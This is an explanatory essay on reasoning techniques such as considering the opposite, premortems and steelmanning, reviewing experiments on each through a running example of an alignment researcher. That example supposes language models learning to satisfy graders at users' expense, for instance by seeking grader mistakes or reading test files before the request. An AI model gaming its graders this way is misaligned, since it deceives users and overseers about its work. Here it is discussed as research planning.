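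In a 2025 study, *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, people trained to think in opposites were better at discovering a hidden rule. In the standard task, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and people propose other sets of three to find out what it is. Many suspect that the numbers must go up by two and propose only sets that do. Someone who thinks of the opposite might try 1, 2, 10 and learn that it fits too, because the rule is just that the numbers increase. An alignment researcher can think of the opposite in the same way, but she has no experimenter to tell her whether her guess fits.

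Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of this general kind of training in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They combined 41 randomised trials that used many methods to teach students to avoid biases, and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. If the trained and untrained groups had the same spread of scores, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students. All the studies they reviewed had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and few showed whether the training helped outside the classroom.

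### When a long list backfires

In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested whether coming up with ten objections works better than coming up with two. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once one knows how it turned out. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some were told that the British had won, others were told that the Gurkhas had won, and a control group was not told the outcome. Some of the students who had been told an outcome then listed ways the other side could have won.

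In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated the probability they would have given to the winner's victory if they had not known the result.

| Group | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, made no list | 58% |
| Knew who won, tried to list two ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Knew who won, tried to list ten ways | 68% |

The students who tried to list ten ways the Gurkhas could have won managed almost nine on average, yet they found the actual outcome more inevitable than students who listed none. Sanna and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to how hard the task feels as well as to what they write. By the seventh or eighth way, a student is struggling and takes this as a sign that there weren't many. The students who tried to list ten did rate the task as harder, and those who found it hardest gave the actual outcome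 the highest probabilities.

The experiment is better evidence that a long list can do harm than that a short one helps. The difference between 54% and 58% was not statistically significant, and each group had only about twenty students.

Sanna and Schwarz reported the effect again in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, in which people listed four or twelve ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, some people contracted their brow muscles while thinking about other outcomes. This made the thinking feel harder, and they also found the real outcome more likely. The same two psychologists worked on all three papers, so a replication by a separate group would add more than another study by them.

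The football and election studies also suggest a remedy. The backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, which is often the right explanation in a young field. An alignment researcher who gets stuck after three objections may be stuck because hardly anyone has studied the question, in which case her difficulty is weak evidence of how many good objections exist. She can also avoid setting herself a quota. The people in the first experiment on overconfidence wrote down all the reasons they could find, which came to about three per question.

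### When details make an outcome seem likelier

Listing objections to a forecast can also weaken one's confidence in it too much. People often argue against a forecast by describing how something else could happen, and a detailed description can make that alternative seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description, or hypothesis, has some amount of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that hypothesis *A* is true rather than hypothesis *B* is

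*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Now divide *A* into two cases that cannot both happen, *A*₁ and *A*₂. According to the theory,

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Listing the specific cases an outcome covers, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, can therefore increase the outcome's total support but not reduce it. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make each one easier to picture. In one of their studies, students judged on average that 58% of deaths have natural causes. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. Unpacking brought the students closer to the truth, since more than 90% of American deaths at the time had natural causes. It makes estimates less accurate when people unpack only one side of a question, or when they already overestimate an outcome's probability.

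The theory also predicts that people's probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Suppose three candidates are running for office and each has a support of 1. Someone judging the first candidate's chances thinks of the other two only as "somebody else" and gives them a combined support of 1.5 instead of 2. The first candidate's probability is then 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. If the person judges the other two candidates the same way, the three probabilities add up to 120%.

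Philip Tetlock found this problem among professionals. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a study of experts' political and economic forecasts that ran for almost twenty years. Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, describes the distinction that mattered most for accuracy. "Foxes", who combine many small ideas and are more likely to see the case for opposing outcomes, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

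Tetlock also had experts on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios of how each country's future might unfold, an exercise organisations use to open people's minds. The hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their big idea, and their forecasts changed little. The foxes, who were already good at considering the opposite, found something plausible in scenario after scenario and raised the probability of each. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%, and their forecasts became less accurate.

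### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more structured version of the technique. Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) sets out the method's eight steps, which are centered on a table. The analyst gives each hypothesis a column and each piece of evidence a row, then marks whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis, since it cannot help to choose between them. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and names future events that would show it to be wrong.

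Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using twelve facts about him. They knew how common each fact was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population, so the correct probabilities could be calculated.

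| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 trained analysts correctly chose Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose choice could be counted. The training did change how people worked. Twenty trained analysts considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight untrained ones. But only three trained analysts took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with thirteen untrained ones.

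Leaving out the tribes' population shares is a serious mistake here. Dividing each correct probability by the tribe's share shows how well the twelve facts alone fit that tribe. This gives about 1.6 for Acanda and 1.5 for Conda, so the facts fit them almost equally well. Conda is far more likely only because it has six times as many people. Heuer's method has no step for this kind of information, and its rule for choosing a hypothesis ignores supporting evidence. Most of the trained analysts did not follow that rule, since nineteen used evidence on both sides and only five relied on inconsistent evidence alone.

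Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities given by analysts in the same experiment. The trained group was slightly less accurate, and both groups gave higher totals when they judged tribes separately than when they judged them together, as support theory predicts. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability and found that Heuer's method did not make their probabilities more consistent with one another.

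Otzipka and Volbert tested whether Heuer's method reduces experts' bias towards the side that hired them. They asked 159 people with training in legal psychology to assess a witness's account of child sexual abuse, and told them that the defence, the accuser's side or the court had hired them. People working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the account than people working for the accuser did. Heuer's method did not significantly change this difference, or how credible people found the witness. But the comparison was demanding, because German practice already requires such experts to consider alternative explanations, and the control group did so too. The result suggests that the table adds little to that practice, but it can't show whether considering alternatives is better than not considering them.

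Swapping the table's rows and columns might help. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that people may do better with hypotheses in the rows and evidence in the columns. An analyst then reads across all the evidence on one hypothesis before going on to the next.

### Reasons against the 30%

The alignment researcher now starts again from her original 30%. At that figure, she is 70% confident that the claim about graders is false, so she needs reasons to think it is true. She writes down three:

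- Graders for programming tasks contain mistakes, the same reason that led to her second estimate of 60%.
- One OpenAI model reasoned about graders more often as its training went on.
- A model that learns to work out how one kind of task is scored may carry the habit over to others.

The OpenAI finding is only a hint, but the other two reasons seem stronger, so she moves her estimate to 40%. She stops at three reasons because she can't think of another good one, and she attributes this to how little anyone has measured.

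Suppose she had instead imagined in detail how the claim could come true. She thinks of five routes:

1. The model learns to look for mistakes in graders.
2. It learns to read the test files before it reads the request.
3. Late in training, developers add tasks so hard that satisfying the grader is easier than helping the user.
4. The model learns to guess from a task's wording how the grader will score it.
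5. A habit that one careless grader rewarded spreads to tasks with careful graders.

Each route seems plausible, so she gives each a 12% chance of making the claim true. She adds them up, gets 60%, and commits a year to the project.

Her first mistake is adding the probabilities, which works only if no two routes can happen together, and these can. If she had added up ten such routes, she would have reached 120%. If the five routes were independent, the chance that at least one happens would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%, which is below her threshold of 50%. The true figure is probably lower, because careless graders would make several of the routes more likely at once.

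Her second mistake is harder to see. Each 12% may be too high because she has just pictured that route in detail, while the ways the claim could be false stayed lumped together as "it doesn't happen". She can check this by describing those ways in the same detail. For example, training might correct the habit as fast as it forms, or later versions might simply understand their users better. If she then judges the claim 75% likely to be false, her two probabilities add up to 122%. Scaling them down to total 100% leaves about 39% for the claim. This is only a rough correction, because it assumes she exaggerated both sides in the same proportion, which she can't know. But she can tell from the 122% alone, without knowing how the experiment will turn out, that she shouldn't commit the year on the strength of her 60%.

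## Imagining that a plan has already failed

The alignment researcher overestimated how likely her claim was after picturing five ways it could come true. A premortem tries to use the same effect to help planners. People who have just drawn up a plan can usually picture it succeeding, so in a premortem they assume it has failed and explain why, which makes failure easier to picture too.

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, presented the technique to managers as the opposite of a postmortem, in which doctors find out why a patient died. It has five steps:

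1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and they go on until the team has recorded them all.
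5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader asks what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong as in an ordinary review. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) adds an assessment of which failures are at all likely, which Klein leaves out. Without it, far-fetched reasons for the failure get as much space on the list as serious ones.

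### Doing it alone

Klein's main argument for the premortem is that it gives people permission to raise problems. Projects often fail, he writes, because people who see what is wrong are reluctant to speak up during planning. He describes a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. During the premortem, a man who had been silent throughout a long meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had the faster version the project needed, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

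A person working alone has no colleagues to fear, so she gains nothing from this licence to dissent. She also has no one else's list of reasons for the failure. If she doesn't know how slow the laptops are, she won't find out by imagining that the plan failed.

A group also gives people a reason to try hard. Klein notes that people feel valued when they point out a weakness nobody else has mentioned. McDermott (2023) recalls that during a premortem Klein led about twenty years earlier, she felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. Someone working alone can stop after two weak reasons without embarrassment.

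A researcher who asks herself whether her plan might fail can answer "probably not" and move on, but once she assumes that it did fail, she has to explain why. She may also find it easier to criticise a plan that she no longer has to defend.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, compared premortems done alone with premortems done in groups. The researchers had 43 students at Michigan Technological University evaluate a plan for dealing with a security breach, which gave everyone at the university five days to change their email password. They expected groups to lose more confidence in the plan, but found no significant difference. With so few students, they could have missed a moderate one. The students also had little reason to hide their doubts about a password policy, so the experiment can't show how much a group gains from a premortem when people are afraid to criticise the boss's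 project.

### The claim of a 30% improvement

Klein supports the technique with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins explains in *The premortem* that researchers compared imagining that an event had certainly happened with considering that it might happen, and found that certainty increased the number of reasons people gave by about 30%. The researchers did not measure whether those reasons were correct. If someone lists thirteen reasons instead of ten, the three extra ones could all be wrong and the result would be the same.

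The error has grown as other authors have repeated it. The 30% refers to a count of reasons, but *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a gain in the ability to identify reasons for future outcomes. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, describes it as a gain in "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes", as if it were evidence that people can predict the future.

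Extra reasons would still be useful if some of them were good. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) that did examine quality. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that detonates near its target instead of on contact. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming.

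A panel of senior academics then scored the risks without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and recommended better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were better at spotting serious risks that the people running that project had missed. This is much better evidence than the 30% figure, because the researchers could compare the teams' reasons with what had happened. But the study had only about twenty teams, and Gallop and colleagues attributed part of the benefit to team members sharing different perspectives, which a person working alone can't do.

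### What happens to confidence

Most experiments on premortems measure how confident people are in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. The study compared five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either list did.

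The students then suggested solutions to the problems, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. This could be reasonable, since a plan deserves more confidence once its main weakness is repaired. But we can't tell from the students' confidence alone whether their solutions were good or whether writing down any solution would have reassured them.

In another experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 53 students rate their confidence in the password plan from 0 to 100 before and after one of three tasks. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed (the premortem), some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. Imagining success made no clear difference compared with the unrelated task, so the drop seems to come from explaining a failure, not just from thinking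 about the future.

The largest set of studies tested people on their own predictions and goals. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) recruited 2,345 people online. In three preregistered studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal. Another 85 solved anagrams in a pilot. After making a prediction or setting a goal, the premortem group imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

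The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure blamed more of it on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

Blaming outside causes is sometimes reasonable, since nobody predicting a basketball game can prevent a player's injury. But the people who imagined doing well at the same tasks gave more credit to things within their control, so the tasks alone can't explain the difference. People seem to explain imagined results in the way that flatters them most. This is a particular problem for someone working alone, because nobody else is there to question the explanation.

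### From lower confidence to better judgment

People in these experiments were less confident after a premortem, but that alone does not show that the exercise improved their judgment. Their confidence became more realistic only if they were too confident to begin with and did not then become underconfident by an even larger margin.

Suppose that a proportion *q* of plans like this one succeed, and a team's confidence that its own plan will succeed is *c*. The wrong level of confidence then adds (*c* − *q*)² to its expected Brier score. If a premortem lowers that confidence by *d*, the expected score improves when

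0 < *d* < 2(*c* − *q*).

So the team must have been overconfident, and its confidence must fall by less than twice the excess. The table shows how much the wrong level of confidence adds to the expected score of a team whose confidence falls from 80% to 65%.

| Share of similar plans that succeed | At 80% confidence | At 65% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |
| 70% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
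| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0625 |

The premortem has the same effect on the team's confidence in every row, but it helps if fewer than 72.5% of similar plans succeed and does harm if more do. An experiment that measures only confidence can't show whether the premortem helped or did harm.

There is evidence that some groups are overconfident to start with. Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, cites studies in which software projects took on average about 30% more work than estimated. Ranges that developers were 90% sure would contain the true amount of work did so only 60–70% of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, which just two minutes of training significantly reduced. Such people would probably benefit from a moderate loss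 of confidence.

Some reasoners are already underconfident. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that language models were systematically underconfident when they judged claims in the light of evidence, even though they could tell true claims from false ones better than chance. Lowering their confidence further would worsen their calibration.

Thinking about failure doesn't always reduce confidence. Jørgensen ran four experiments with software developers in Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland and project managers in Norway. Some participants spent little time identifying risks and others spent much more. The developers who worked harder on the risks gave lower estimates of the work required, and across the experiments the extra effort made people more confident. Jørgensen had chosen simple projects so that the extra effort would be unlikely to turn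 up anything important.

One of his explanations is that people start with the worst risks, so by the end of a long list they have trivial ones in mind. Another is that listing risks makes people feel in control of them. He also considers Sanna and colleagues' explanation, that people are misled by how hard it is to add to the list. His participants identified risks without first assuming that the project had failed, so these experiments don't show that premortems backfire. But people doing a premortem could easily make the same mistake if they compete to produce the longest list.

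A premortem can also distort a choice between plans. Suppose a researcher considers two projects equally promising but does a premortem only on her favourite. If her confidence in it falls by 15 points, the other project looks better, although she has learned nothing about how the two compare. To compare them fairly, she would have to do a premortem on both. If her confidence in each then fell by the same 15 points, she would be no closer to knowing which to choose.

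### Results when people carry out the plan

A better test of premortems is how well the plans work. *Premortem light* (2016) tested a shortened version on 48 Michigan Tech students training to become military officers in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. Small teams completed six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used the premortem for three challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often, and took no longer overall.

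This is the most encouraging of the Michigan Tech experiments, because the researchers measured the cadets' performance as well as what they thought. It also suggests that the benefit doesn't require hours of discussion. But the cadets worked in teams on short tasks, where mistakes became obvious almost at once.

*SIMMER* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked through structured checks for possible failures before it wrote each plan. Across 100 tasks, this reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan, from an average of 0.55. The checks were more specific than an instruction to imagine that everything had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show what a plain premortem would do. But it suggests that thinking about failure can improve a plan when it directs attention to problems the planner can fix.

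In a long project, a team can identify a problem early, write down a solution and still not act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, who were spending a year making computer games. Early in the year, each team did a premortem and came up with about 18 reasons its game might fail and 17 ways to prevent this. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, but surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the premortems helped in other ways.

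### The researcher's failed programme

The alignment researcher goes back to her original estimate of 30%. Because this is below her threshold of 50%, she drops the project on graders and plans a two-year programme that assumes the claim is false. She will compare successive versions of a model on automatically graded tasks to find out which changes in training make it more useful. If later versions increasingly satisfy their grader at their users' expense, their scores will rise even if the model becomes no more useful.

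She now imagines that it is early 2028 and the programme has failed. She writes down four reasons:

| Reason for the failure | What she would change now |
|---|---|
| Later versions had learned to satisfy the grader, and she found out only in month 20 | Begin with tasks where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, and compare early and late versions |
| The company supplying the versions stopped sharing them | Obtain all the versions before starting |
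| The field moved too fast | Nothing |
| The problem was harder than anyone could have known | Nothing |

She can change the programme's design in response to the first two reasons, but the last two only excuse its failure. She controls neither the company's decision nor the speed of the field, but she can protect herself against the company's decision. In a similar example from Klein, an executive imagined that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. The team couldn't stop the chief executive from retiring, but it could look for a second supporter.

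She can sometimes turn an excuse into a useful reason by making it more specific. "The field moved too fast" might mean that, by the end of the first year, developers had stopped training models in the way she was studying. In that case, she should aim to have publishable results after six months. She can't think of anything similar to do about the problem being too hard, so she crosses that excuse out.

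None of this gives her a reason to change her 30%. She assumed that the programme had failed, so being able to explain the failure is no evidence that it will happen. Her confidence in the programme may still drop, say from 70% to 55%. That would bring her closer to the truth if fewer than 62.5% of such programmes succeed, and further from it if more do. Nobody has records of enough similar programmes to know which is the case.

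But she can decide whether to run the early comparison without settling either number. Suppose it takes two months and would reliably reveal the problem. If she skips it and the claim about graders is true, she loses 20 months, so at 30% her expected loss is six months (0.3 × 20). Running the comparison takes two months whatever happens and avoids the larger loss, so it is worth doing as long as she gives the claim more than a 10% chance. If it would catch the problem only half the time, that figure rises to 20%, still below her estimate.

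## Building the strongest case for the other side

Besides looking for faults in her own estimate and plan, the alignment researcher can make the strongest argument she can for a view she rejects, which is called steelmanning. Users of LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk discuss how to reason, call it the opposite of strawmanning, which means attacking a weak version of an opponent's view.

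### Steelmanning and similar exercises

People often confuse steelmanning with three other ways of taking an opposing view seriously. Suppose a shopper says organic food is better because it is natural, and a sceptic thinks this is a bad reason.

- **Charitable interpretation:** the sceptic looks for the most sensible thing the shopper could have meant, perhaps that farmers grew the food without synthetic pesticides.
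- **Steelmanning:** the sceptic looks for the best argument for organic food, whoever holds it. One candidate is that a single company has a monopoly on ordinary crops, and that buying organic weakens it.
- **The ideological Turing test:** the sceptic writes a defence of organic food and sees whether people who buy it take the writer for one of them.
- **Devil's advocacy:** a supermarket's directors all want to drop its organic range, so the chair tells one of them to argue for keeping it.

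The monopoly argument may be better than anything the shopper would have said, and a sceptic who finds it convincing has a reason to buy organic. But many shoppers have never thought about monopolies and simply prefer what is natural, so the sceptic would learn very little about them from the steelman.

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which a critic of a view tries to pass for a supporter. He named it after Alan Turing's test for machines, which a computer passes if people can't tell it from a human. In both tests, passing is meant to be a sign of understanding, so a critic who passes presumably understands the view as a supporter does. The people who hold the view decide who passes, whereas someone who writes a steelman alone has to judge its strength herself, and she already thinks the view is wrong.

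### Steelman solitaire

Steelman solitaire turns the exercise into a whole debate with oneself. A person writes a claim, then the strongest argument against it, then the strongest reply to that argument, and continues until she runs out of replies or one side convinces her. She uses a program for nested lists, so that each reply sits under the argument it answers. Under the monopoly argument, for instance, she might write that buying organic would not weaken the company, or that several companies own rival crops, so there is no monopoly to break.

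She gives each argument a short name and starts with the objections most likely to rule a claim out. When one argument defeats another, she marks the loser as settled and notes what beat it.

The method's author gives several reasons to use it. People who know they should consider objections often stop after the first one, and the method reminds them to answer it and then question their answer. They can change their minds without losing face, because nobody else is there. They can look for reasons that would persuade them, whereas a real opponent may offer only the reasons he found persuasive himself. They also have a record of why they believe what they do.

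The author reports reaching much better conclusions this way than by thinking without a structure, but this is one person's experience and includes no check on whether the conclusions were right. The stopping rule is also a weakness. If the writer stops when she runs out of replies, she may just be tired, and if she stops when she feels convinced, she can do so as soon as her favourite side is ahead. Since she writes both sides, any fact she doesn't know is missing from both.

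### Hearing arguments from people who believe them

John Stuart Mill thought people should not have to supply both sides themselves. He argues in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who can't answer the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion, even if his own reasons are good. Such a person should suspend judgment. If he picks a side anyway, he is following authority or his own inclination.

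Mill thought people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and "defend them in earnest", not just from their own teachers, who present them together with refutations. Otherwise they would not meet the arguments in their most persuasive form or feel the full difficulty that the true view has to overcome. He thought that nearly all educated people failed to do this, including those who could argue fluently for their own opinions, and so could not tell whether their conclusions were true.

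Mill writes that if an important truth has no opponents, it is indispensable to imagine them and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. For Mill, then, steelmanning is what one does when there is nobody to ask. An alignment researcher may be in that position when few people have thought about the question, but not when a colleague at the next desk disagrees.

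### The dispute over steelmanning

Modern critics worry that a steelman replaces what people believe with what the writer would believe in their place. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* takes an example from a blog post about ancient Rome. The Romans had a kind of welfare, and a modern reader making the best case for it might say that it helped the poor. According to the blog post, the Romans themselves justified it by the might of Rome and the worship of a goddess, so a reader who made this better argument would misunderstand them.

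Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) objects that steelmanning is also condescending, because it tells people what the correct version of their argument is. In its example, someone recasts the rhetoric of the Westboro Baptist Church, a group notorious for its anti-gay protests, as concern about the nation's moral fibre, which makes the church sound more reasonable than it is.

The best-known criticism of steelmanning is Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), which calls it a useful skill for occasional use, such as brainstorming, but a bad habit in ordinary arguments. Bensinger argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that people get it wrong when they are also trying to make the belief look good. He would rather have each person try to pass the other's ideological Turing test, by which he means describing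 the other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not imitating their jargon.

Bensinger quotes two people who had often seen others steelman their views. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the improved versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, said a steelman is usually weaker than the argument it replaces.

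Davis (2024) replies in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* that people usually argue to learn about the world, not about each other. Davis couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think it worth the time to learn how. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they criticise his ideas, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. But if a critic's objection is flawed and would be serious once repaired, Davis wants to repair it, because otherwise he learns nothing. Programmers do the same when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes. He quotes a 2008 remark by Steven Kaas that if you want to produce truth, you "will fix your opponents' arguments for them".

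Davis and Bensinger agree on more than their titles suggest. Davis accepts that some people who think they are improving an argument are making it worse, and that the ideological Turing test is the remedy. Bensinger, in the comments on his post, accepts that anyone asking whether a claim is true should consider all the strong arguments on both sides, whoever thought of them. Much of their dispute is about how to hold a conversation. An alignment researcher working alone has no one to misrepresent or offend, and she wants to know whether her claim about graders is true, so Davis's reasons fit her situation better.

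Another commenter on Bensinger's post gives a reason to steelman that is specific to AI risk. People who find the first arguments they hear convincing are more likely to read further, so those who know the arguments best may be a biased sample. Sceptics who lost interest early may have had a good point they never developed, which someone better informed could develop for them.

The criticism that most affects a person working alone is that people build steelmen from what they already believe (Dybdahl, 2024, *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning*, and the discussion under it). If a view rests on a different understanding of how things work, they pick out the part that fits their own and miss the rest. Dybdahl argues that the errors that persist in a community are mostly of this deeper kind, because its members find and fix the shallow ones anyway. Asking the other person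 to approve the steelman may not help much. Dybdahl describes correcting one correspondent's attempts for months, over hundreds of emails, without success.

A similar problem arises when people disagree about values. Suppose one person favours a policy because it protects privacy and another opposes it because it leads to deaths. If the first person tries to build the second person's strongest case by asking whether dropping the policy might be better for privacy, she will find that it isn't and conclude that her opponent has no case. This matters under deep uncertainty, where people may not agree on how to value the outcomes.

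A commenter on Dybdahl's post describes an exercise run by the philosopher Peter Boghossian, in which two people on opposite sides of an issue each write down their best reason and then guess what the other wrote. The guesses are usually wrong. Boghossian then asks whether the guessed reason is better than the real one, and the commenter couldn't remember anyone saying yes. This is one person's recollection, and people may be reluctant to admit that an opponent has improved on their argument. The wrong guesses are harder to dismiss, because each person had to name only one reason.

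### Sincere dissent and role-play

Mill's preference for real opponents is partly testable, because an experimenter can keep the arguments the same and change only whether the person making them seems to believe them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth did this in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In one of Nemeth's experiments, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They chose from eight ranges, the lowest ending at $75,000 and the highest starting above $525,000. Nemeth had picked a case for which everyone would favour less than $150,000. All the messages on the screens were scripted. Each participant saw two others agree with her. Depending on the condition, the third agreed too, argued sincerely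 for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical words.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

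Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a script. The group either didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew she believed the opposite of what she argued, or knew she believed what she argued. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. These three versions did not differ on any measure. Sincere dissenters, who said the same words without having been asked to, prompted more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the devil's advocates.

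Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with a role-player because they can't change the role-player's mind. If so, a person writing a steelman is in a poor position, because she always knows that she is only playing the advocate. But Nemeth and her colleagues studied people who listened to a devil's advocate, and thinking up the arguments oneself might have a different effect. They also counted thoughts and solutions in tasks that had no correct answer, so their experiments couldn't show whether sincere dissent brings people closer to one.

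Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates, mostly because it compares them with no challenge at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, who found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. In a paper on groups that make decisions in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk report that earlier studies found groups also did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice and no conflict. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone also puts forward a rival plan, helped too.

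These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because a devil's advocate can be better than nobody and still worse than a person who really disagrees. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began.

Much of the older research did measure accuracy, using tasks in which people learn to predict an outcome from several clues and experimenters can check the predictions. But Schweiger and colleagues called the results comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry equivocal. They found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the outcome, and questioned whether the experiments had represented either method properly. A task with a few numerical clues and a known answer is also very different from a question about what training does to a model's aims.

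### Writing an imagined dialogue

*Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity* (Zavala and Kuhn, 2017) reports the closest experiment to steelman solitaire. Sixty undergraduates, working alone, read about a troubled city and two candidates for mayor. Half wrote a dialogue between two television commentators, each backing a different candidate. The other half wrote an essay on the merits of both. The dialogue writers compared the candidates far more. Students compared them using several pieces of evidence at once in 25 of the 30 dialogues, but in only nine of the 30 essays.

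Everyone then wrote a short television script supporting the candidate they preferred. The two groups' scripts contained about the same number of ideas, but the ideas were different.

| In the television scripts | After writing a dialogue | After writing an essay |
|---|---|---|
| City problems mentioned, on average | 2.07 | 1.23 |
| Candidates' proposals mentioned, on average | 3.53 | 2.27 |
| Unsupported claims, on average | 0.20 | 1.07 |
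| Students who made any unsupported claim | 20% | 60% |

A typical essay writer praised one candidate as reliable and bright, while a dialogue writer might point out that the other candidate had no plan for teenage crime. Finally, the students read two conflicting histories of an invented war. Eight of the essay writers treated the disagreement between the histories as one about facts that someone could know for certain, and none of the dialogue writers did.

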